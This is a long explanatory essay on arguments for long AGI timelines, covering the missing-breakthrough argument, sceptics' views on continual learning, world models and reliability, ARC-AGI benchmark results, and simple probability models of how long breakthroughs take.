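# Long timelines to AGI: the argument from missing breakthroughs, its forecasting record and its consequences for policy

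## What does it mean to expect AGI only after decades?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work about as well as people. Some researchers expect it within a few years, from today's methods with more computing power and data. Others expect it to take decades, and one of their main reasons is that they think AGI needs new ideas, which come slowly and unpredictably. The date matters because governments and safety researchers have to decide how much to prepare now.

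### Thresholds, medians and intervals

Definitions of AGI vary widely in how much they require. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has long pursued "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a phrase from its charter that Franzen (2026) quotes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

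Others had announced the arrival of AGI much earlier. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, recalls a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that AGI had arrived because language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Anyone who expects AGI in 2050 must be using the word differently from Agüera y Arcas, so a forecast of a late date means little until its author states what sort of system would count.

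Transformative AI, unlike AGI, is defined by its effects. The term means AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of scientific progress. The two thresholds can be years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, separates the moment a capability first exists, usually inside a laboratory, from its deployment in products and from the onset of measurable change in society. Computer scientists tend to forecast when a capability will first exist, while economists tend to forecast when society will measurably change. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

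The wording of a question can move a forecast by decades. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of that 69-year gap to deployment, which only the second question includes, but they also warn that answers to such surveys depend heavily on framing.

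In AI forecasting, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI passes a stated threshold. Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2120. The forecaster's median is 2050, meaning that AGI is as likely as not to arrive by then. The 80% interval runs from 2031 to 2120, which leaves a 10% chance that AGI comes sooner and a 10% chance that it comes later or never. This forecaster has a long timeline but still thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI within five years.

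Real forecasts look much like this one. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, reproduces the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading proponent of short timelines. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His single most likely year is 2028, his median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. So even he gives about a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years. Ord, whose own median for transformative AI is 2038, suspects that much of the disagreement comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions. That seems right, but it doesn't remove the disagreement, since a median of 2030 calls for different plans than a median of 2050.

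### How "long" shrank

The meaning of "long" timelines has changed within a few years. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, compares the debate before and after ChatGPT. In the earlier debate, people with "short" timelines argued that extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, and that preparation should start at once because it could take decades. People with "long" timelines replied that they saw no evidence that such AI would come in the next 30 years. Toner cites a 2016 post as an example of how much defence even a modest claim needed then. It took 8,500 words to argue that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was better than 10%.

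Many people who now argue for long timelines expect human-level AI in ten to twenty years, a forecast that used to count as a short timeline. The average forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus fell even further, from about 50 years to about 5. The podcaster Rob Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (July 2026) describes a takeoff lasting until the mid-2030s as the slow case.

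People who follow AI closely have changed what they consider a long timeline. One reader of Toner's essay objected that a room of computational physicists, asked whether AI would soon be able to do their jobs, had laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". Some economists expect a similarly long wait; William Nordhaus thinks it may exceed a century. A useful definition has to fall between these usages. Here, a long timeline is one whose median is about twenty years away or more, which is among the later forecasts within the field but common outside it.

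### The argument in four premises

The case from missing ideas turns on three terms. Scaling means improving AI by enlarging models, data, training and computing time without changing the basic method. That basic method is the paradigm: at present, large neural networks that developers train on text and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. A breakthrough is a new idea that opens a kind of capability which more computing power, data or tuning of existing methods would not have produced. With these in hand the argument runs:

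1. Today's systems lack something that AGI needs.
2. Scaling and ordinary engineering will not supply it.
3. The missing ideas arrive slowly and unpredictably.
4. Human researchers will remain the limit on how fast they arrive.

Therefore AGI is probably decades away.

The conclusion depends on all of these claims. If the first is false, only deployment is left to wait for, and Brockman's remark at the Astra launch may be true.

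The second premise needs its own support, because something AI lacks now need not be a barrier. Wiblin says that in autumn 2025 much of the AI industry was talking about a series of interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Their theme was that AI could not do significant jobs until it became far more reliable, could keep learning on the job, or underwent some other major change of design. Two months later programmers were handing whole projects to AI agents. Wiblin knows of no progress on any of the supposed blockers that would explain this, and credits more data, computing power and reinforcement learning. Systems had been too unreliable to use until scaling made them reliable enough. So a proponent of the argument has to find a deficiency that persists as models grow, which is much harder to establish than a deficiency in the current model. The episode does not rule out such a deficiency,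 and Wiblin still thinks current methods may be unable to train original insight or the ability to learn from few examples.

Many people accept the first two premises but do not have long timelines. The Turing Award winner Yann LeCun argues that current kinds of language models can never reach human-level intelligence because they lack an internal model of the world, grounding in the senses and the ability to plan. Yet Sarma and colleagues report that in 2024 LeCun expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail of later dates. He is working on a replacement for these models, and someone who thinks they know roughly what the missing idea is can reasonably expect it soon.

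Those who say AGI needs new ideas disagree about the third premise. Sarma and colleagues associate the view that targeted innovations will be enough with AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s, and the view that deep learning itself will hit fundamental limits with AGI in the 2050s or later.

The fourth premise is that humans will go on setting the pace of research. Estimates of how slowly ideas arrive depend on it because they are based on the record of human researchers. But AI that falls short of AGI might still be good enough at research to find the missing pieces. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong form of scepticism that answers this objection. On this view, present systems may lack both the capacity for AGI and the capacity to invent the designs that would reach it, because such inventions take conceptual leaps these systems cannot reliably make.

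The fourth premise is easier or harder to defend depending on what the first says is missing. If the missing ingredient is originality, the two premises are either both true or both false. If it is something else, the first could be true and the fourth false. For instance, AI managers in the experiments Wiblin surveys run shops and cafés badly, but a system that is hopeless with suppliers and paperwork could still devise a better training method. As Wiblin says, nobody knows how broad a range of skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without people.

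An argument with four necessary premises has to be strong at each step. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. To raise that chance above one half, the average for each premise has to be about 84%. Someone whose only ground for expecting a late date is this argument needs slightly more confidence than that before their median moves decades out, because slow and unpredictable ideas sometimes turn up early. This doesn't refute the argument, since a person can be 95% sure of each premise, and someone who doubts the argument may have other grounds for expecting a wait.

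### Long timelines that need no missing idea

Some of those other grounds concern adoption. The economic sceptics, as Sarma and colleagues call them, may grant that AGI could come soon but expect it to transform the economy only in the 2040s or later, because regulation, reorganisation and physical construction take time. The standard precedent is the electrification of factories, where productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after electricity was first adopted. Someone can hold this long timeline to transformative AI with any view of when AGI will exist.

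Limits on computing power affect progress towards AGI more directly. Wiblin expects that by 2030 the AI industry will use such a large share of the world's chips and memory that it can no longer grow by diverting them from phones and games. Training would then scale up more slowly, even without a shortage of ideas.

Ege Erdil's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) makes the fullest case on these grounds. Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gave a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, about twenty years away, and around a 30% chance that it would happen within ten years.

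Erdil uses revenue to gauge how close AI is to taking over remote work, since no benchmark measures this. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States and perhaps $20 trillion worldwide. AI would roughly have taken over that work when its revenue matched what those jobs pay. Erdil uses the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, as a stand-in for the industry's. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. If it kept adding the same number of dollars each quarter, as it had since early 2023, it would take centuries. Erdil chooses a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% at each doubling, and cites the internet as a precedent. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average through the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since.

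A sudden acceleration could overturn this projection. The most commonly proposed cause is a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without needing many more chips. Erdil gives about a 10% chance that this will produce a tenfold speed-up, lasting at least a few months, within a decade. Erdil considers a researcher's job as messy as other remote work, so AI will not master it much earlier. Experiments also require computing power and data, which extra thinking cannot replace, and many important software advances work only at large scale.

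The last part of the case is the cost of running AI once it exists. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at open-ended online research. Erdil infers that AI will have no great advantage in the last jobs to be automated, and will need at least as much computing power as the brains now doing them. If each brain performs an estimated 10¹⁵ operations per second, humanity's total is around two thousand times the capacity of all Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024. If current price trends continue and spending is $10 trillion a year, AI's computing power would be about ten times humanity's total in twenty years.

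Some of this already looks wrong. Wiblin reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading AI company, grew at an annualised rate of 700% over the first half of 2026, although Erdil had expected growth to slow. But six months is a small part of a twenty-year forecast, and the internet boom also lasted a decade before it collapsed. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, analysed a set of software tasks and found that the cost of running AI stayed at around 3% of a human's cost even as the tasks grew longer. This counts against Erdil's third point, but only for software, where AI is strongest, and that point was about the jobs AI would automate last. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, which charts the published medians of prominent forecasters, still shows Erdil's among the latest in April 2026. Every forecaster on the chart who revised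 a date between January and April of that year moved it earlier.

Erdil does not deny that AI research needs new ideas, but ties their arrival to computing power for experiments, which money can buy and analysts can count. Different evidence should therefore change the two kinds of long timeline. A glut of chips, or a few more years of doubling revenue, should make Erdil's median date earlier. Someone who accepts the four premises would learn little from either, and has to watch instead whether AI systems keep failing at the same things as they get larger.

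## What do sceptics say today's AI still lacks?

Sceptics tend to name the same five weaknesses: AI doesn't learn continually on the job, needs far more examples than people do, has a poor grasp of the physical world, plans badly over long stretches, and makes too many mistakes. If one of these weaknesses is real and AGI needs the missing ability, the first premise of the argument holds. The second premise is harder to defend, because scaling and ordinary engineering have already reduced several of them.

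### How many researchers doubt scaling

The figure sceptics cite most comes from a survey of 475 people that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, ran for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). In it, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and a fifth were students.

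The 76% figure may be based on well under 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer on. Only about 55% took the questions on reasoning, and 31% took those on robots and other AI with a body. The survey is also nearly two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since. The question was about method and didn't mention a date, so someone could agree that scaling won't be enough and still expect AGI by 2030.

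Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, held roughly that view. In a January 2025 interview he said that AI still lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and consistency, and that it could not yet invent a scientific theory. Tom Zahavy, also of DeepMind, shares that last doubt in a paper on creative leaps. Hassabis nevertheless thought AGI was probably three to five years away. A list of unsolved research problems doesn't show when they will be solved, and this one may be incomplete, but his forecast makes more sense if the missing ideas are few and large laboratories can find them quickly. On that reading Hassabis accepts much of the first two premises and rejects the third. Reasoning has since advanced so far that Yann LeCun, among the firmest sceptics, readily grants that AI can prove theorems.

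### Learning on the job, and from few examples

A language model does nearly all its learning before anyone uses it. Developers train it, then freeze the strengths of the connections in its network. A customer can correct the same mistake every day for a month and see it again the next day, unless the correction is in the text the model reads before it answers. With continual learning, a model would keep learning while people use it.

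The 2025 blog post *Continual Learning* calls continual learning the missing piece of AGI. It builds on a comparison of AI with the range of human mental abilities by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who found practically no progress in long-term memory storage. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the AAAI panel listed the same gap, along with the lack of episodic memory, which stores particular events.

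Developers have since found ways round part of the problem. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open problem in mathematics, yet it did poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model's score tripled after the company changed two settings. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning as it played. The other, compaction, condensed older material so that the model did not run out of room. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got beyond the first on the official setup.

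The network was the same in both runs, so part of what looked like an inability to learn from experience was an inability to keep notes. This counts against the view that the games required continual learning. But notes can replace only some kinds of learning. An accountant who forgot everything overnight could read a client's file in the morning and carry on, but notes would do little for a trainee surgeon who lost each day's practice. Puzzle games are also short, so they give little indication of whether notes can replace several years' experience in a job. Of the five weaknesses, the inability to learn from experience still looks like one of the better candidates for a missing idea.

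Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook, said on a February 2026 podcast that AGI was several major breakthroughs away (summarised in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell*, 2026). He said people can learn from four or five examples what a current system might need four or five billion to learn. He called the present paradigm "fundamentally impoverished" and said that scaling had merely let the industry pretend otherwise.

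Russell's explanation is that since 2012 the field has trained circuits when it should have been looking for programs. A few lines of program can add two numbers of any length, because they repeat one step as often as necessary. A simple circuit has a fixed number of steps, so it needs separate parts for each digit and must be larger to add longer numbers. A learner that fills in the circuit part by part may need examples that exercise every part, while one that found the program would need only a few.

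This argument is weaker than it sounds as a limit on what today's systems can compute. A reasoning model writes out a step, reads what it has written and continues, so it can repeat a step as many times as needed. It can also write a program and run it. Russell knows that the industry has moved from scaling language models to scaling reasoning, and rejects both as routes to AGI. He is still right that the network needs enormous amounts of data to become good at any of this. But a trained model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training, and that ability has improved a great deal.

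### LeCun's four-year-old

According to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and raised a reported $1 billion for AMI Labs, a company that builds world models as an alternative to language models. A world model is a system that predicts how its surroundings will change if it takes a given action, so it could plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

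To show what text leaves out, LeCun compares a language model with a small child. The calculation, as 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reports it, starts from the 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that make up nearly all public text on the internet. Each takes about three bytes to store. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second:

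- Text: 20 to 30 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes = 0.6 to 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes
- Child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The text used to train a large language model and the visual data a young child takes in each come to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes. A person would need thousands of years to read that much text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

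The arithmetic is right, and it shows that text is a small part of what people have to learn from, but it doesn't show that AI needs the rest. A byte count measures how much data a channel carries, not how much anyone learns from it. Most of what a child sees in one second is the same as in the second before, while text contains only what people thought worth recording. People blind from birth receive almost none of those 10¹⁴ bytes and still grow up with full human intelligence. LeCun could reply that they learn about objects and space through touch, movement and hearing. They do, but that would mean contact with the world matters rather than the number of bytes.

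The comparison is also hard to reconcile with Russell's complaint. If everything a child sees counts as training data, people need more data to learn than they seem to. A teenager who learns to drive in a few hours, for example, has already spent sixteen years watching things move.

A shortage of visual data doesn't call for a new idea either, since developers can train models on video. But LeCun expects present methods to fail there. He argues in IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics because they consist of predictable sequences, while most of what happens in the world is much harder to predict. A model that tried to predict every pixel of a street scene would waste computation on details such as leaves and reflections. AMI Labs is developing a joint-embedding predictive architecture, which turns visual input into a compact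 description, then predicts the next description and ignores unpredictable details. Unlike the byte count, this argument supports the second premise, though it rests on a prediction about how an experiment will turn out.

Progress in robotics so far supports LeCun's view. In Seoul in October 2026, he pointed out that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with chores that a ten-year-old manages without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). He added that nobody has built a level-5 self-driving car, one that can drive without help anywhere a person can. Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, described a similar problem at a conference in August. He said the largest bottleneck was weak generalisation, meaning that robots cope badly with situations unlike those they trained on (文汇报, 2026, *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？*).

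The driving example supports the sceptics less clearly than the household one, because driverless taxis already carry passengers within limited areas and the public expects far fewer crashes from them than from teenagers. Although its respondents had doubts about scaling, the AAAI report found no intrinsic obstacle to human-level robots and suggested that researchers might already have some or most of the building blocks.

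How much robots matter to AGI is also uncertain. AGI is about cognitive work, so a system that could do every desk job but couldn't load a dishwasher would qualify. LeCun therefore has to show that a poor understanding of physical cause and effect also impairs desk work. It might for an engineer, or for a surgeon planning an operation. The proofs and the software suggest that a lot of cognitive work doesn't require that understanding.

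### Long plans and reliable work

Hierarchical planning means breaking a large task into smaller ones, and those into smaller ones still, while revising the whole plan when something goes wrong. Hassabis and the AAAI panel both listed planning among the gaps. Of the five weaknesses, planning now seems perhaps the least likely to require a missing idea. GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed, a video game that takes a person dozens of hours, and programmers now hand whole projects to AI agents. But in experiments Wiblin describes, AI managers run shops and cafés badly, which shows that planning still fails in messier settings. This may be because a new idea is needed, or because running a café gives a system so little practice with clear results.

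Planning and reliability are hard to separate, because errors add up over a long task. If a task requires 100 correct steps in a row, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish it about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90% of the time. A modest improvement in each step can therefore turn a useless agent into a useful one, which may look from outside like a new ability. That would explain the sudden jump in the usefulness of AI agents that Wiblin describes.

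The same calculations can support the sceptics if reliability requires too much data. Suppose that every tenfold increase in training data halved the error rate. Cutting errors from 1% to 0.1% would then take about 2,000 times as much data. For some kinds of work that much data doesn't exist, so scaling could not achieve the lower error rate in practice. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that if language models disappointed economically, reliability would be the most likely reason, although he did not expect them to disappoint.

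Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI report, thinks that reliability does need a different design. Brodsky's *Beyond big models* reports that she was struck that systems able to solve olympiad problems could still fail at simple arithmetic, and that she wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, which works by explicit rules. Of those who answered the AAAI's questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system that reasons as well as people.

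AI systems still make mistakes. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) describes users reporting failures in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month that it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. But a language model that hands its sums to a calculator program gets them right. Rossi could fairly call this combination a hybrid system, though it is equally fair to call it a language model with an added tool.

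### A benchmark built to expose the gap

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, argues that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system learns new skills. A model trained on most of the world's text may know a great deal and still learn new skills inefficiently. Chollet said in 2024 that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the field into language models (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

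ARC-AGI makes this view testable. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that changes the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles in the private test sets are unpublished, so memorisation helps little. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games with no stated rules or goal (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). A player has to explore, guess what winning means, and plan.

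OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on the second version of the ARC-AGI test when Chollet and colleagues (2025) presented it in *ARC-AGI-2*. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the tests, found in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve every game and that leading models scored under 1%. Later ARC-AGI-3 scores appear in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). A harness is the software around a model that shows it the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

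| Test | Date | System | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | – | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Leading models | Official | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
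| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |

ARC-AGI-2 remained difficult for AI models for about eighteen months, and ARC-AGI-3 for about six. Sceptics can still make a limited objection based on efficiency, which Chollet emphasises. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost beside performance, and the 62.7% run cost $26,000, which is expensive for simple games. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, points out that the test doesn't prove AGI, despite its name, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he expects plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. He is probably right about both. But in 2025 these puzzles were among the best evidence that scaled-up models lacked something, and they no longer are.

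### Was it a breakthrough or scaling?

Some of the gain came from engineering. The same GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, and Constantin credits the harness for the higher score. But the change of harness can't account for all of the gain, because the score on the standard harness also rose from 62.7% to 70.3% between September and November.

It is harder to say what changed inside the models. ARC Prize's analysts found that GPT-6 Astra wrote a compact symbolic description of each game, recording where the parts were and what each control did. Marcus, who has campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that builds symbolic models of the world, called this extraordinarily vindicating. On his account, AI has gained something sceptics said it lacked. But if Astra picked up the habit through more training of the usual kind, scaling supplied it, and the second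 premise was wrong about this ability. If OpenAI's researchers designed it in, the sceptics were right that it required an idea, but wrong if they thought the idea was far off. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how Astra works, so for now they can't tell which happened.

Ideas clearly did matter in the public competition that ARC Prize runs alongside its tests of commercial models. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Entrants' programs run offline, so they can't use a giant commercial model. Faisal attributes the progress to symbolic reasoning and to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself while it works on a problem, a small-scale form of learning on the job. Small teams with far fewer resources than OpenAI therefore achieved roughly the same score, though on a different set of puzzles.

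Distinguishing a breakthrough from scaling is even harder in advance, because a breakthrough has to supply something that scaling could not, and nobody can check that before trying. The distinction also changes over time. A sceptic in 2022 might have said that language models would never reason well without a new idea. Developers did then add something, large-scale reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning, but today that counts as part of the paradigm, and doing more of it counts as scaling. Both the sceptic and someone who bet on scaling can therefore claim to have been right.

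A sceptic can still make a testable prediction by naming a task that people find easy and saying that the next few generations of models will fail at it. ARC-AGI came close to being such a prediction, and models went on to solve it. Household chores and driving anywhere have remained unsolved for much longer. One difference is that a computer can score a puzzle, a proof or a piece of code at once, and reinforcement learning depends on scoring huge numbers of attempts. Scoring a month of managing a café takes far more time and money. LeCun exempts mathematics and programming from his criticism, and Marcus suspects that Astra does best where answers can be checked. The most defensible form of the second premise may therefore be that scaling won't produce competence at work whose results take a lot of time or money to judge.

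That version has held up through 2026, but it is narrower than the one most sceptics began with, and developers may still get round it by building good simulations of such work or training models to be better judges. Sceptics who were confident of the second premise because of abstract puzzles should now be much less confident. Those who relied on the evidence from robots have much less reason to change their minds, though they still have to explain why AGI needs a robot's skills.

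## How long might the missing breakthroughs take?

The third premise in the case for a late date is that researchers find missing ideas slowly and unpredictably. The wait could be seven years or seventy, depending on how many ideas are missing and how often researchers find one. Combining those two numbers in a simple model is much easier than estimating them.

### Three ideas at one a decade

Suppose AGI needs k more breakthroughs, one after another, and they arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year. "At random" means that the chance of a breakthrough in the next year doesn't depend on how long researchers have already waited. The mean wait is 1/λ years for one breakthrough and k/λ years for all of them.

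Take k = 3. After t years the work is unfinished if researchers have made none, one or two of the three breakthroughs. Those outcomes have probabilities of e^(−λt), λt × e^(−λt) and (λt)²/2 × e^(−λt). Subtracting all three from 1 gives the chance of having every missing idea by year t:

1 − e^(−λt)(1 + λt + (λt)²/2)

If breakthroughs come once a decade on average, λ is 0.1, and after ten years λt is 1. The chance of having all three by then is 1 − 2.5/e, or about 8%. Other values of k give very different results at the same rate:

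| Breakthroughs missing | Mean wait | Median wait | 80% interval | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 7 years | 1 to 23 years | 63% |
| 2 | 20 years | 17 years | 5 to 39 years | 26% |
| 3 | 30 years | 27 years | 11 to 53 years | 8% |
| 5 | 50 years | 47 years | 24 to 80 years | 0.4% |

Someone can accept that AGI needs a breakthrough without expecting a long timeline. If breakthroughs come once a decade on average, the median wait exceeds twenty years only when at least three are missing.

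In the model, researchers also have to find the ideas in order. Laboratories are already working on world models and continual learning at the same time, though some ideas may well depend on others. If three searches ran in parallel, each taking ten years on average, the last would finish after about 18 years on average instead of 30. The chance of finishing all three within ten years would be 25%.

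### A pessimist with doubts

The 8% is right only for someone who is certain that three ideas are missing. Few people should be that certain, given how many supposed barriers have already given way to scaling. Suppose a pessimist gives 70% credence to the three-breakthrough model and 30% to the possibility that AGI needs no breakthrough and has even odds of arriving within ten years. The chance of AGI within ten years is then:

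0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 50% ≈ 21%

Nearly three-quarters of that 21% comes from the possibility that AGI needs no breakthrough, which the pessimist considers less likely. To calculate the whole distribution, we assume that in this case AGI also has a 50% chance of arriving in each later decade if it hasn't arrived already. The median is then about 22 years, and the 80% interval runs from about 5 to 50 years. Allowing for doubt about whether a breakthrough is needed lowers the early end of the interval from 11 years to about 5, but hardly changes the late end.

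### Where the numbers could come from

The obvious way to estimate λ is to count past breakthroughs in AI. One count might include the deep network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, the transformer design behind today's language models in 2017, and large-scale reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning in 2024. That makes three in about twelve years, or one every four years. A stricter historian could count only one breakthrough in forty years, because all three refine neural networks trained by backpropagation, a way of adjusting a network's connections that caught on in 1986. If three ideas are missing, the mean wait for all three is 12 years on the first count and 120 on the second.

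Counting more finely also changes k, because someone who calls small advances breakthroughs should expect AGI to need more of them. Suppose each breakthrough in the original model is split into four smaller ones, so that k is 12 and λ is 0.4. The mean wait is still 30 years, but the chance of finishing within ten years falls from 8% to about 0.1%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI. The chance falls because the total of twelve short waits varies less than the total of three long ones.

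There is even less evidence for estimating k. Issawiki's *List of breakthroughs plausibly needed for AGI*, a short page on a personal wiki, suggests looking through an encyclopedia of the cognitive sciences and Judea Pearl's work on causality, then trying to estimate how many insights an AGI would take, but the result would be a guess. The sceptics' list of five weaknesses doesn't give a reliable count either, since some may need no breakthrough and the list may omit others.

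Mathematics has better records of how long problems stay open. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal took conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, noted when mathematicians posed and settled each one, and fitted a curve to the share still open after a given time. The half-life was 117 years, or about a 1 in 170 chance of a solution in any given year. At that rate, three missing ideas that had to be found one after another would take about 500 years on average.

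Bergal warns that the sample is biased. People may forget old conjectures that nobody solved, and a conjecture can become famous because it was hard. The rate may also be out of date. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported in August that Astra, then an unreleased OpenAI model, had made ten mathematical advances, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős. Many mathematicians called such results a phase transition in what AI can do in their field. The bigger difficulty is that a conjecture is a single fixed statement, often with few people working on it, while there may be several ways to reach AGI, and some of the world's richest companies are looking for them.

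### Davidson's prior

Tom Davidson (2021) tried to combine several weak records of this kind in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth founded the field of AI. Each year this person learns how much effort is going into AI and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing about how good the systems are. To count as AGI in the report, a system must also cost no more than a person doing the same work.

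The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After n failures in a row, the rule puts the chance of success at the next attempt at 1/(n + 2). If each year since the field's founding in 1956 counts as an attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020, so the chance of AGI in the following year was 1/66, and the chance by 2036 was about 20%. But applied in 1956, the same rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project.

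Davidson's remedy is to replace the 2 with a larger number, N. The yearly chance then starts at 1/N and falls to 1/(N + n) after n failures. To choose N, he looked at how often people achieve other things that resemble AGI in some way:

| Comparison | Yearly chance it suggests |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) |
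| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or on stricter assumptions below 1/300 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

Davidson considers all four arguments fairly weak and the conjectures the least informative. He thinks the first comparison is the most relevant, but it rests on 11 successful projects, with a median completion time of 75 years, and leaves out the fields that failed.

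He settled on a starting yearly chance of 1/300, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Sixty-four years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/364, because anyone who thought from the start that AGI would be hard already expected those failures. The familiar complaint that researchers have been trying for decades and getting nowhere therefore has little force.

Davidson also tried versions in which AGI requires several separate breakthroughs. With the chance of success in the first hundred years fixed at about 25%, the chance by 2036 rose slightly, from 4.2% with one breakthrough to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred. It rose because needing many breakthroughs makes success in the early decades very unlikely, so more of the fixed 25% falls in the later ones. These versions don't assume that any particular number of breakthroughs remained in 2020, and there might have been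 only one. To argue for a long wait from 2026, a sceptic has to show that several are still missing, which is harder than showing that AGI needed several to begin with.

### More researchers, faster ideas?

The number of people working on AI has grown enormously, and this should affect λ. If λ started at one breakthrough a decade and rose in proportion to the number of researchers, and that number grew by 11% a year, the median wait for three breakthroughs would fall from 27 years to about 13. The chance of having them within ten years would rise from 8% to 26%.

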